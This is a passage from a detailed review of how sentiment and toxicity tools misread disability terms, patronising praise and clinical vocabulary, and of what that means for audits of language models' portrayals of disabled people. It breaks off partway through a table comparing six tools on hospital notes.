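- clinical terms: autism spectrum disorder, attention deficit disorder, depression, hearing loss, visual impairment
- everyday terms, chosen by reading 2,000 tweets: autistic, physically handicapped, mentally handicapped, deaf, blind
- terms for non-disabled people: neurotypical, enabled, non-disabled, visually enabled, allistic (which means "not autistic")
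- common adjectives: good, new, great, big, high

The next table gives the average change in score, called ScoreSense, when a term from each group fills the gap. For the two versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier, a rise means the text was rated more toxic.

| Tool | Clinical | Everyday | Non-disabled | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
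| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google Cloud | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Toxic-BERT, original | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are biased against disabled people, but the evidence of bias in Google's tool is weak. Its scores fell slightly more for the common adjectives than for either group of disability terms, so this table gives no reason to think that it singles out disability.

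The "unbiased" Toxic-BERT did worse than the original here, although its developers trained it on data from a competition about reducing this kind of bias. Half of the rise in its score comes from "mentally handicapped", which added 0.25. Many people now consider that phrase outdated or offensive, so it's less obvious that a toxicity classifier should ignore it. Hutchinson and colleagues separated recommended phrases from the rest, but BITS doesn't.

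LabelDistance follows the same pattern for the two lexicon tools. VADER's values are 0.47 for clinical terms and 0.17 for everyday ones, and TextBlob's are 0.00 and 0.72. LabelDistance doesn't measure the share of sentences that turned from positive to negative, although Venkit and colleagues describe the VADER figures that way. Both versions of Toxic-BERT have values between 0.82 and 0.93 even though their average scores barely moved, probably because very few of the sentences count as toxic.

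### Why VADER and TextBlob react to different terms

VADER appears to score clinical terms more negatively than everyday ones, and TextBlob appears to do the reverse. The results for individual terms, in Venkit and colleagues' appendix, suggest a more mundane explanation for this pattern.

| Term | VADER | TextBlob | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit disorder | −0.569 | 0.000 | −0.382 |
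| Depression | −0.473 | 0.000 | −0.309 |
| Hearing loss | −0.239 | 0.000 | −0.341 |
| Visual impairment | 0.012 | 0.000 | −0.358 |
| Autism | 0.007 | 0.000 | −0.248 |
| Blind | −0.316 | −0.445 | −0.264 |
| Deaf | 0.012 | −0.337 | −0.305 |
| Autistic | 0.012 | −0.185 | −0.336 |
| Mentally handicapped | 0.012 | −0.100 | −0.154 |
| Physically handicapped | 0.012 | −0.012 | −0.188 |

Six of the ten terms have practically no effect on VADER's scores. Its average fall of 0.05 for everyday terms comes entirely from "blind", since the other four don't affect the score. The larger fall for clinical terms comes from three phrases. VADER looks up single words, so it scores the "loss" in "hearing loss" as it would in "the loss of her keys", not as part of the name of a condition.

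TextBlob takes its word list from Pattern, an older Python library, and the list seems to consist mostly of adjectives. *Update TextBlob Sentiment Lexicon*, a guide to adding words to the list, explains that each entry has a confidence value showing whether a person rated the adjective by hand or the rating was inferred. TextBlob gives negative scores to the adjectives "blind", "deaf" and "autistic" but no score to the nouns "depression" and "autism".

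So comparing the two groups of terms largely means comparing nouns with adjectives. As a result, VADER gives a lower score to the person-first "a child with hearing loss" than to the identity-first "a deaf child", and TextBlob does the opposite. Two researchers could score the same posts with different tools and reach opposite conclusions about which wording is more negative.

DistilBERT lowered the score for all ten terms, which fits the idea that it learned a general association with disability. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The individual results average about −0.33 for clinical terms and −0.25 for everyday ones, while the group results in the same paper are −0.13 and −0.15. Venkit and colleagues don't explain the difference.

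The effect of a disability term on DistilBERT's score also depends on the rest of the sentence. In the 2021 results, "I am a ___ student" averaged −0.998 with everyday disability terms and 0.602 with terms for non-disabled people. With the same everyday disability terms, "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden" averaged 0.874. A researcher therefore can't measure the effect of a word like "blind" once and subtract it from every text.

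### How the choice of terms affects the result

The clinical list includes two terms that seem likely to lower the score even if the tool has no bias against disability. "Depression" is an ordinary word for misery as well as a diagnosis, and "hearing loss" contains the word "loss". Removing "depression" shrinks VADER's average fall for clinical terms from 0.25 to 0.20. Removing "hearing loss" as well shrinks it to 0.18, and "attention deficit disorder" accounts for all of that remaining fall. VADER still fails the test, but the 0.25 fall comes from three phrases rather than from clinical language in general.

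The comparison list has the reverse problem. It includes "good" and "great", and almost any description of a person will look negative next to "great". This doesn't affect the falls in score for disability terms, because ScoreSense compares each sentence with a version that has no group term. It matters only if someone compares the table's columns with each other.

The published figures may not come from that list. In VADER, the word "good" gives an otherwise neutral sentence a score of 0.44 and "great" gives it 0.62. Even if the other three adjectives have no effect, the five should raise such sentences by about 0.2 on average, but the reported rise is 0.04. TextBlob's figure is stranger, since it rates "good" at 0.7 but its average for the group is negative.

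Venkit and Wilson used different adjectives in 2021: "ordinary", "presentable", "tall", "stout" and "muscular". They noted that TextBlob scored "ordinary" as negative. The 2023 paper reports the same averages for each template as the 2021 paper, even though the list of adjectives had changed. The comparison figures most likely still come from the old adjectives. That would make the comparison fairer than it looks, but anyone using it should rerun the test.

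### Testing the terms in real posts

Venkit and colleagues used 4,201 sentences adapted from Reddit and Twitter posts about disability to answer critics who object that template sentences are artificial and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They replaced "disability" or "disabled" with each term from the four groups and compared the scores with those of the same sentences without any group term. These baseline sentences scored as neutral, so the subject of the posts doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

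VADER's average score was −0.27 with clinical terms, −0.13 with everyday terms and 0.02 with terms for non-disabled people. DistilBERT's averages were −0.44, −0.41 and −0.12, respectively.

This is the right kind of reply, but the evidence is weaker than a count of 4,201 sentences implies. Venkit and Wilson report that the sentences come from only 211 originals, 70 from Reddit and 141 from Twitter, each in about twenty versions. A statistical test that treats every version as independent will overstate how certain the result is. The substitutions can also produce nonsense. For example, "The disabled parking space was taken again" would become "The depression parking space was taken again".

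In the 2021 paper, all twelve Reddit averages for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT are identical to VADER's averages for the first three BITS templates. This looks like a copying error. The 2023 paper combines Reddit and Twitter, so readers can't tell whether the error affected the later results.

The Twitter figures from 2021 don't have this problem. VADER's average scores there were −0.21 for clinical terms, −0.10 for everyday terms and 0.04 for non-disabled ones. Hutchinson and colleagues also used real sentences, and replacing "she" with "a deaf person" usually leaves a sentence that someone might write. There is therefore reasonable evidence that tools react to disability terms outside templates, but the exact size of the reaction in real posts is unclear.

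### Trained classifiers and 93 stigmatised groups

DistilBERT is the only trained sentiment classifier in BITS that researchers can download and run. Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023), in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, tested it alongside SiEBERT and two classifiers trained on tweets. They took 93 stigmatised conditions from a psychology study, chose 29 others for comparison, and put each into two plain sentences, such as "They are people who have depression."

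All four classifiers gave negative labels more often to the stigmatised conditions. The difference was 65 percentage points for DistilBERT, 58 and 51 for the two Twitter classifiers, and 28 for SiEBERT. Both Twitter classifiers have a neutral label, so the lack of one can't fully explain the difference. All four classifiers labelled "They are people" positive or neutral, but labelled "They are people who are completely deaf" negative.

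That last pair of sentences is better evidence about disability than the overall differences. The 93 conditions include being a sex offender, belonging to a gang and having been raped, while the comparison conditions include being healthy, wealthy and beautiful. Even a perfect measure of how pleasant language is would score those lists very differently. For disability, the only comparison term is "fertile", which is a sensible counterpart to "infertile" but not to "deaf" or "autistic". All four classifiers also labelled the sentences about Caucasian people negative, so some of them may score group labels negatively in general.

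Mei and colleagues also had six language models fill in a missing word in sentences about situations such as renting a room to someone with each condition or working with them. When the models filled in more negative words for a condition, the sentiment classifiers also tended to give it more negative labels, with a correlation of 0.79. Developers build such classifiers on language models, so the classifiers may inherit these associations before they are trained to recognise sentiment. But Mei and colleagues combined the results from all the models and didn't check whether each classifier resembled the model it was built on.

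SiEBERT had the smallest difference, and it also passed Rickman's check for gender in care records. But a classifier that scores "he" and "she" alike can still score a text lower for containing "deaf", so researchers need to test it with the terms that distinguish the groups they study.

### Measuring a language model with a biased tool

These results create a problem for anyone who uses the same tools to audit language models. If a language model describes a blind teacher and a sighted one in otherwise identical words, VADER will give the blind teacher's description a lower score, and an auditor may mistake VADER's bias against disability terms for bias in the language model.

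In *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022) used VADER to look for bias in BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. They cite the 2021 finding that public sentiment tools react to disability terms, so they removed the disability term before scoring.

In one example, BERT completes "a man has" with "changed" and "a deafblind man has" with "died". VADER then scores the second sentence without "deafblind", so any difference in score must come from the words "changed" and "died". Across 7,500 sentences per model, disability terms lowered the score by 0.06 for both BERT and GPT-2, and terms for non-disabled people raised it by 0.01. In BITS, clinical terms themselves shifted VADER's scores by about four times as much as that 0.06 fall, so leaving the terms in could easily have outweighed the effect of the completions.

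The same study also tested 11 sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. In the set with the largest effect, disability terms lowered the score by 0.18, but non-disabled terms lowered it by 0.14, so most of the fall wasn't specific to disability. Venkit and colleagues suggest that words such as "neurotypical" occur mainly in discussions of disability and pick up the same associations. This is plausible but would need a separate test.

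Removing a disability term only stops that term from affecting the score. If a model completes "The deaf man is" with "blind", VADER will still lower the score because of "blind" after the researcher deletes "deaf". The problem is much worse in longer texts. A story about a woman who loses her hearing may mention loss, a diagnosis and a silent room, and a researcher can't delete all of these without removing what the story is about.

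Deletion can also leave a broken sentence, which will hardly affect a lexicon tool's score but might affect a trained classifier's. Hutchinson and colleagues avoided this in 2020 when they tested BERT with Google's sentiment tool. They had BERT complete sentences such as "A deaf person is ___", then put each predicted word into "A person is ___" and scored that sentence. For most disability phrases, more of BERT's words scored negative than for phrases that didn't mention a disability. Venkit and colleagues (2022) cite Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021) as showing that BERT perpetuates explicit bias against disabled people.

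Even a clean result shows only that the model chose less pleasant words. "Died" is unpleasant, but it doesn't demean anyone.

### Recent studies with the same tools

No rerun of BITS seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but researchers have continued to use VADER to compare texts about disabled and non-disabled people, sometimes without describing any step to remove the disability term.

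*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 language models on 234 ordinary questions and 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability. In a typical pair, the ordinary question is how parents can support children's education at home, and the other is how they can support children with vision impairments. Depending on the model, between 50% and 62% of the answers about disability had a lower VADER score than the answers to the matching ordinary questions, by the study's measure.

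Even if mentioning a disability made no difference, up to about half of the answers would score lower by chance, so those percentages are less striking than they sound. The formula, as printed, also counts a pair as worse when both answers score exactly zero. The study reports a significant fall in Llama 3.1 8B's average score for questions about visual impairment, so the effect may well be real there. But an answer about hearing will probably contain the phrase "hearing loss", which lowers its VADER score however good the advice is.

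In a study of image descriptions, VADER disagreed badly with another measure. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to describe pictures of people, then asked again with a mention that the person might have a disability. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, did worst on VADER, with lower scores after the mention in 86% of pairs. A language model acting as judge found pitying or deficit-focused framing in none of them, but it found that GPT-4o fully or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. Some of the fall in VADER scores may therefore come from the wording of refusals. The judge could also have missed bad framing, but a researcher using only VADER would have singled out GPT-4o for a fault that the judge never found.

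Attempts to validate these tools can also be circular. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) provides VADER and TextBlob scores, along with labels from a neural network tool called Stanza, for a large collection of posts about social groups. It tests validity by checking whether posts about marginalised groups score lower than posts about dominant ones. A tool that lowered a post's score just because the post named a marginalised group would pass that test.

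Agreement between tools has a similar weakness. *VLBiasBench* (2024), a test of bias in models that process images and text, supports its use of VADER by noting that VADER and SiEBERT rank models similarly. But some disability terms themselves affect both tools' scores, so the tools could agree because they share this fault.

Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, studied the same 93 conditions without sentiment scores. They asked three language models for yes-or-no advice, such as whether a doctor should refuse to treat a new patient with a given condition, and counted the answers that discriminated. This avoids the circularity because no sentiment tool interprets the answers. However, it measures only discrimination in advice, not the tone of a longer description.

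### Which tools have changed

The results that Venkit and colleagues reported for VADER in 2023, including its reaction to "blind", probably still apply to the version available today. Two websites that track software projects give different dates for the last update to its public code (November 2022 on Good First Issue and March 2024 on Ecosyste.ms), but neither shows any sign of a new word list.

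TextBlob's word list also seems stable. TextBlob comes with its own copy of Pattern's list, which is 540,708 bytes in both Debian's 2015 and 2018 packages, so it probably didn't change between those years. Researchers can open TextBlob's copy and check it for the terms they plan to study.

Researchers download DistilBERT and SiEBERT as files, so the same saved version will keep giving the same scores. Google runs its service on its own computers and can replace the model at any time. The results from 2020 and 2023 describe the service as it was then, so researchers who use it now need to run the test again.

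## Praise and condescension that score as positive

A sentiment tool can lower a text's score because of the word "deaf" even if the writer thinks well of deaf people. It can also give a high score to a text that belittles a disabled person in friendly words.

### Warmth without competence

The stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, describes stereotypes by how people judge a group's warmth (whether its members mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) treats the two judgements as independent, so people can see a group as kind but incapable.

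According to *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026), a study of how image generators depict disability, people often see disabled people this way. The model also links stereotypes about a group to how people feel about it and treat it. Groups that seem warm but incapable tend to attract pity, and groups that seem neither warm nor capable tend to attract contempt.

A single score can't represent two independent judgements. Suppose a reader rates two portrayals of a woman for warmth and competence, each from −3 to +3. The first shows her as very kind but a little helpless (+3 and −1), and the second as fairly kind and fairly capable (+1 and +1). Both portrayals average +1, but only the first is patronising.

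Patronising writers rarely say outright that someone is helpless, so sentiment tools usually miss even the −1. In the "bless her" sentence about the woman who filled in a form, the writer only implies a low opinion of her competence, so AFINN scores it as positive.

Condescension can also score as negative. *Towards Patronizing and Condescending Language in Chinese Videos* (2024) describes a test of a facial-expression tool on 240 samples from videos about vulnerable groups. The tool labelled some patronising expressions "happy" although they conveyed superiority and contempt. Overall, though, it detected more anger, sadness and disgust in the patronising videos than in the others. Perspective API also gave the patronising transcripts a higher average toxicity score, 0.37 against 0.24, though hate speech usually scores above 0.7.

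Herold, Waller and Kushalnagar (2022) used the stereotype content model to look for disability bias in language models that assistive technologies build on. According to Bombieri and colleagues, the study found that BERT tends to associate disabled people with negative stereotypes and to present disability as a medical problem of the body. BERT is much older than modern chatbots, so this result doesn't show how those chatbots would describe a disabled person.

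Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) asked disabled people about answers from LaMDA, a Google chat model from 2022. According to the summary in *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (Li, Kamaraj and colleagues, 2024), participants recognised misconceptions they regularly met in real life, such as the belief that disabled people want someone to "fix" them. They also objected to answers that treated disabled people as a source of inspiration for everyone else. The 2023 study's title begins "I wouldn't say offensive but...", which suggests why a toxicity classifier might give such answers low scores. "I hope they find a cure for you soon!" can insult someone who doesn't want a cure, though it is kind to someone who does.

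### The "Don't Patronize Me!" dataset

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) is the best-known collection of patronising text. It contains 10,637 paragraphs from news stories published between 2010 and 2018 in 20 English-speaking countries. Each paragraph contains one of ten keywords, such as "homeless" or "refugee", and in 1,116 of them the keyword is "disabled".

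Two annotators labelled each paragraph as patronising, borderline or not patronising, and a third settled the cases where one chose patronising and the other chose not patronising. All three had backgrounds in communication, media or data science. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues don't say whether any of them was disabled.

The two main annotators reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 41%, which rose to 61% after the researchers left out paragraphs that either annotator had called borderline. So even people who had studied the guidelines often disagreed about whether a paragraph was patronising. In the end, 995 paragraphs counted as patronising.

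The annotators then marked the patronising passages and sorted them into seven categories. The table shows their agreement on each category and the F1 score, out of 100, of the best overall detector, a version of RoBERTa the researchers trained on this data.

| Category | What the writer does | Agreement (%) | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced power relations | Speaks as someone in a position to help others or grant them rights | 58.4 | 89.4 |
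| Shallow solution | Presents a small charitable act as life-changing | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| Presupposition | Assumes things about the group without good evidence | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| Authority voice | Speaks for the group or tells it what to do | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Metaphor | Softens hardship with figurative language | 52.7 | 43.4 |
| Compassion | Describes hardship in flowery detail to arouse pity | 66.4 | 78.1 |
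| The poorer, the merrier | Admires people for virtues that hardship supposedly gives them | 66.7 | 20.5 |

"The poorer, the merrier" is the category closest to inspirational framing. One example describes a woman who draws strength from living with her disabled mother. Paragraphs with the keyword "disabled" supply 12 of the category's 64 passages, more than those with any other keyword, but only 7% of all the patronising passages. The numbers are small, but they fit the complaint that journalists like to use disabled people as inspiration.

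People agreed most about "the poorer, the merrier", but RoBERTa did worst on it, scoring 20.5 compared with 89.4 on unbalanced power relations. This difference exaggerates the problem, because common categories are easier to get right by chance. Random guessing scores 58.5 on unbalanced power relations and only 8.1 on "the poorer, the merrier". RoBERTa also had only 64 examples of the rarer category to learn from.

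*Pre-Training Language Models for Identifying Patronizing and Condescending Language* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from a later test, in which RoBERTa classified paragraphs only as patronising or not, without identifying the type of condescension. It detected 70.5% of the paragraphs in the category "the poorer, the merrier", about the same as for unbalanced power relations (69.8%). The 70.5% figure is based on only about 40 paragraphs. Most patronising paragraphs also belong to several categories, so RoBERTa may have detected pity or talk of charity in the same paragraph rather than the admiration.

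### How well detectors find patronising text

In the 2020 study, RoBERTa achieved an F1 score of 70.6 at detecting patronising paragraphs. This probably overstates how well it would do on the whole dataset, where 9% of paragraphs are patronising, because rarer cases are harder to find without raising false alarms. About a quarter of the test paragraphs were presumably patronising, since random guessing was correct in 24.8% of the cases it labelled patronising, and that rate should roughly match their share of the test set.

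Later results are much lower. RoBERTa scored 53.3 in the 2022 study. *Xu at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) reports that a RoBERTa system scored 54.6 and came 26th out of 78 teams in that year's competition. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) trained BERT on most of the dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, where it scored 52.8. It found about half of the patronising paragraphs, and 43% of the paragraphs it flagged weren't patronising. All these detectors use small models from 2018 and 2019, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well a current large language model would do.

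### Do the patronising paragraphs have high sentiment scores?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between these labels and sentiment scores, even though running VADER over 10,637 paragraphs would take a few minutes.

The closest evidence comes from the 2022 study by Pérez-Almendros and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa to label the sentiment of about 60,000 tweets before training it to detect patronising language. The sentiment training raised its F1 score on the second task from 53.3 to 54.5. They suggest that the model learned from the tweets to associate helping others with positive sentiment, which is useful because many patronising paragraphs praise the helper. But training first on hate speech instead raised the score further, to 55.4, so sentiment was not especially useful. The experiment also doesn't show whether patronising paragraphs would get high or low sentiment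 scores.

Patronising passages probably get both high and low sentiment scores. A lexicon tool would probably give "The disabled olympians, they have a genuine heart" a high score. But the compassion category has 888 passages, against 64 for "the poorer, the merrier", and many of the 888 describe misery in detail. One describes the "broken windows and decaying walls" of a building where migrants sleep. It would probably get a low score, even though the annotators found both examples patronising. If the high and low scores cancel out, patronising paragraphs as a group could get the same average score as ordinary news.

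### A higher score as a sign of less bias

Two studies of model-written text found very positive VADER scores and drew almost opposite conclusions from them.

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They combined 41 disabilities with five genders and four social classes to produce characters such as "a blind lower-class woman". For every character, each model wrote a three-sentence self-description in the first person and a story of five or six sentences about the character completing a task. The researchers prompted the models not to state outright who the character was.

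GPT-4's texts had the highest average VADER score, 0.83, compared with 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.64 for Llama 3. Li and colleagues describe the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a marked reduction in bias. They also scored the texts with the regard classifier and published enough figures to combine the results for all the texts about disabled characters.

| Texts | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
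| 2,460 about disabled characters | Average VADER score | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| The same 2,460 | Positive regard | 71.1% | 71.4% |
| The same 2,460 | Negative regard | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| 58 with no disability in the prompt | Average VADER score | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The drop in negative regard gives Li and colleagues some support, as does the narrowing of the sentiment gap from about 0.15 to 0.09, although there were only 58 comparison texts. But GPT-4's texts about characters with no stated disability also became more cheerful, so about half of the rise in its VADER score may have nothing to do with disability. The share of disabled characters presented favourably in its texts hardly changed.

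For prompts that mentioned a disability but no gender or class, the average VADER score rose from 0.65 to 0.70, while positive regard fell from 66% to 55%. Either change could easily be chance, since there were only 82 texts per model, but a researcher using only one of the measures might have missed the conflict between them.

The scores for particular disabilities are harder to explain as differences in bias. Among the self-descriptions with no stated gender or class, characters with intellectual disabilities had the highest average score, at 0.97, followed by characters with Down syndrome at 0.96. Characters with PTSD had the lowest, at −0.62. The high scores could mean that the models are less biased against people with intellectual disabilities. But text that repeated the stereotype of people with Down syndrome as always happy and affectionate, which combines high warmth with low competence,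 would score just as high. Someone would have to read the texts to find out which explanation is right.

VADER's scores also misrepresented the tone of some texts. In one story by Llama 3, a man with depression lives in a home that "felt like a prison he couldn't escape", and his family's concern adds to his guilt. VADER scored the story 0.83, the same as GPT-4's overall average. The story mentions a smile, a loving family, hope and strength, and these words apparently outweighed the rest.

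Li and colleagues warn in their limitations section that the high scores might reflect "inspiration porn", and they call for human annotators. If they are right, GPT-4's higher score could mean that its text is more patronising than GPT-3.5's.

### A higher score as a sign of idealisation

Bombieri and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's open model Mixtral to imagine being a disabled person and write a social media post. The prompts covered disability in general, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression. Each model wrote 360 posts.

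The researchers compared these with 1,250 posts by disabled people from six Reddit communities. They used Mixtral to find posts whose writers described their own disability, and three people then checked the selection.

VADER labelled 96.4% of Gemini's posts and 99.7% of GPT-4o-mini's as positive, with Mixtral in between. It labelled 53.1% of the Reddit posts as negative. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models idealise disabled people's lives and leave out much of the difficulty.

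They also looked for words much more common in one collection than the other. The models more often used "grateful", "proud", "journey" and "victory", while the Reddit users more often wrote "pain", "job", "money" and "tired". Model-written posts tended to follow the same plot, in which a challenge leads to growth and then acceptance, but many of the Reddit posts had no such happy ending.

The two studies use different standards. Li and colleagues generally treat a higher score as better. Bombieri and colleagues compare the score with what disabled people write about themselves, so a score can be too high. VADER can't show which standard is right because it measures only how pleasant the words are.

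The conflict is clearest for depression. Li and colleagues noticed that characters with depression often got low sentiment scores and concluded that the models were biased against people with depression. One model-written self-description begins "Every morning feels like wading through a dense fog" and scores −0.89. Bombieri and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral and Gemini each write 60 posts in the character of a depressed person, then ran a separate depression detector on the posts. It found signs of moderate depression in none of GPT-4o-mini's posts, one of Mixtral's and 15 of Gemini's. They took this as evidence that the models hide real suffering. A model that wrote more gloomily about depression would therefore look more biased in the first study and more realistic in the second.

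Both concerns are reasonable, because a model stereotypes depressed people whether it portrays them all as miserable or all as celebrating small victories. Bombieri and colleagues point out that one disabled person might enjoy being presented as a model of resilience while another might find it disrespectful to the pain they have to endure.

### Are the model-written posts and the Reddit posts comparable?

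The gap between the model-written posts and the Reddit posts is very large, but part of it may come from comparing different kinds of writing. Every prompt asked the model to introduce itself on social media, where people usually try to sound likeable in introductions, whereas people often go to a Reddit community because something has gone wrong. Bombieri and colleagues reply that these communities don't present themselves as places for venting. Still, "advice", "vent" and "rant" are more typical of the Reddit posts than of the model-written ones.

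Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the type of writing matters. Their prompts told the models not to name the character's condition, so a model had to convey depression by describing how it feels, and it produced the dense fog. A prompt for a social media introduction lets the model name the condition and then express gratitude. The two studies used different models, however, which could also explain the difference.

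But the type of writing doesn't explain everything. One prompt asked for the emotions the person had felt that day, and another asked for a question or suggestion to the community, which is close to what people post on Reddit. GPT-4o-mini's 99.7% means that 359 of its 360 posts scored as positive, so at least 59 of the 60 it wrote as a depressed person did, whatever the prompt asked for.

The depression community doesn't explain the gap either. Even if VADER had labelled all 204 of its posts negative, about 44% of the remaining Reddit posts would still have been labelled negative. An earlier version of the study, *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), also reports that the detector found signs of depression in posts from all six communities.

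VADER tends to push longer texts towards the ends of its scale (saturation), which affects how to read the percentages. The posts average more than 200 tokens, and only two of the 1,250 Reddit posts counted as neutral. Suppose a post contains twelve rated words, each worth 2 points, positive or negative. It scores −0.72 if seven are negative and five positive, and +0.72 if those counts are reversed, so changing two words turns a clearly negative post into a clearly positive one.

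Of the Reddit posts, 53% were negative and 47% positive, so many of them may mix good and bad experiences in similar amounts. "Mostly negative" would describe such posts poorly. The percentages also don't show how positive the models' writing was, because VADER labels a post positive whether its word ratings add up to 1 or to 30.

Saturation can't explain why the two collections differ, though. The model-written posts are only slightly longer, averaging 222 to 248 tokens depending on the model, compared with 208 for the Reddit posts. VADER's scoring of disability terms can't explain the difference either. The models used "blindness" and "depression" more often than the Reddit users did, which should have lowered the models' scores if it had any effect.

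A more serious problem is that the study includes no Reddit posts by people without disabilities. If half of such posts also scored as negative, the contrast would mostly be between Reddit users and chatbots. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that it is hard to identify them because people rarely mention that they aren't disabled.

The researchers also asked the same models for posts by "a person", with no disability mentioned, and almost all of those posts were positive too. So the models' positive tone isn't specific to disability, and the VADER scores alone don't show that the models idealise disabled people more than anyone else.

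The wording of the posts is better evidence. When writing as a disabled person, the models more often used words such as "proud", "strength" and "victory", while as "a person" they wrote more about careers, adventures, sunsets and dinner. The posts by "a person" mostly described a nice day and largely lacked the plot of challenge, growth and acceptance. Some differences in vocabulary follow from the prompts, since one in six prompts for a disabled character was about experiences of disability. But the prompts didn't call for victories or rule out everyday subjects such as dinner. This looks like inspirational framing. Bombieri and colleagues found it by studying words and stories, because VADER had rated both sets of posts as almost entirely positive.

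### Complaints that score as negative

The Reddit posts also show the reverse error. Disabled people need unpleasant words to write about pain, poverty or discrimination. The words typical of their posts include "pain", "money", "unemployed", "homeless", "debt", "afford" and "denied". A person who writes that the benefits office has denied their claim again and that they can't afford the rent isn't demeaning anyone. A researcher who treated low scores as a sign of ableism would wrongly flag this post, as they would the sentence about the college that excluded a disabled student.

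If a moderator used VADER to hide everything negative in these communities, more than half of the posts would disappear. Most of the remaining posts would presumably be more cheerful, and readers would get a picture of disabled life closer to the one the models produced.

A low score doesn't prove that a post is harmless. One user of the blind community remembers hating "every blind person I went to school with" and finding them awful, before the writer realised that this anger was really self-directed. The writer repeats the contempt for blind people to explain how it developed. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the post demeans anyone, and they can't use the score to decide.

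Pérez-Almendros and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They told annotators in their guidelines that a harsh description of a hard life can sadden a reader without being condescending. But even a detector trained specifically on condescension can mistake anger about how the state treats people for pity towards them. One paragraph in their dataset is a complaint that the government's "chronic underfunding of social care" leaves vulnerable patients without a lifeline. The annotators decided that it wasn't patronising, but RoBERTa flagged it. The researchers think the strong adjectives caused the error, since phrases like "excruciating pressure" also appear in writing that invites pity.

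## Clinical and care vocabulary read as bad feeling

Unpleasant words in a Reddit post about pain or a denied claim usually come from an unhappy writer. A nurse, however, writes "severe pain, unable to stand" in a care record because the nurse on the next shift has to know, and she would write the same about a patient she was very fond of. Researchers have nevertheless run sentiment tools on medical notes for more than a decade, in some cases to find out how staff feel about their patients.

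### Words for conditions and words for help

"Impairment", "disorder", "dependent" and "unable to" describe a person's body or daily life, but they tend to lower sentiment scores because of how people use them elsewhere. In a product review, "unable to" normally introduces a complaint, and a classifier trained on reviews may well respond the same way to "unable to climb stairs". Lexicon tools have this problem with any clinical word on their list. The 2015 version of AFINN rates "impaired" at −2, and in BITS "attention deficit disorder" lowered VADER's scores more than any other disability term.

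Care vocabulary has the opposite effect. AFINN scores "care", "help" and "support" at +2 each, which makes sense for tweets but produces odd results in a care record. Here are two invented entries.

"Mr Ali's mobility is impaired" scores −2.

The sentence "Mrs Jones's mobility is impaired, and she needs help at meals, support in the bath and care through the night" scores +4, with −2 for "impaired" and +2 each for "help", "support" and "care".

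Mrs Jones needs far more help than Mr Ali, and her score is six points higher. Neither entry expresses an attitude. A social worker who lists what people can't do will tend to produce lower scores than a colleague who lists the help the same people get. The heading "Care and support plan" on a form also adds four points to every record.

Sentiment tools can also misclassify specialist vocabulary. *Examining a sentiment algorithm on session patient records* (Huisman, Kraiss and de Vos, 2024) tested a Dutch lexicon tool on 460 records by therapists about eight people with eating disorders. Although its developers had adapted it to mental health care, the tool counted "exercising" and "compensating" as positive in the record of a patient with anorexia, for whom both are usually bad signs. It counted "emotion regulation" and "body experience" as negative, although the two human raters saw no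 sentiment in either phrase.

The tool's agreement with each rater was only fair (a kappa of 0.29), while the raters agreed with each other much better (0.68). Part of that difference arose because Huisman and colleagues had the raters score only the patient's feelings, which the tool could not separate from the therapist's.

### Six tools on the same hospital notes

Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test of this kind in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*. They used six tools to score each patient's notes day by day. The 793,725 notes were written by doctors, nurses and other staff at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and covered 41,283 hospital stays that included intensive care.

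Three of the tools (Opinion, AFINN and EmoLex) only look up words. Pattern (the library that supplied TextBlob's word list) and sentimentr also adjust for words like "very" and "not". CoreNLP is a trained classifier from Stanford that labels whole sentences. For each tool, Weissman and colleagues divided the positive points by the total of positive and negative points, so a day's notes with 3 positive points and 1 negative point would score 0.75.

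| Tool | Median share positive | Odds ratio for death on the same day (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.50 | 0.25 (0.07–0.89) |
| AFINN | 0.56 | 0.65 (0.23–1.87) |
| EmoLex | 0.60 | 1.89 (0.41–8.69) |
| Pattern | 0.63 | 0.09 (0.04–0.17) |
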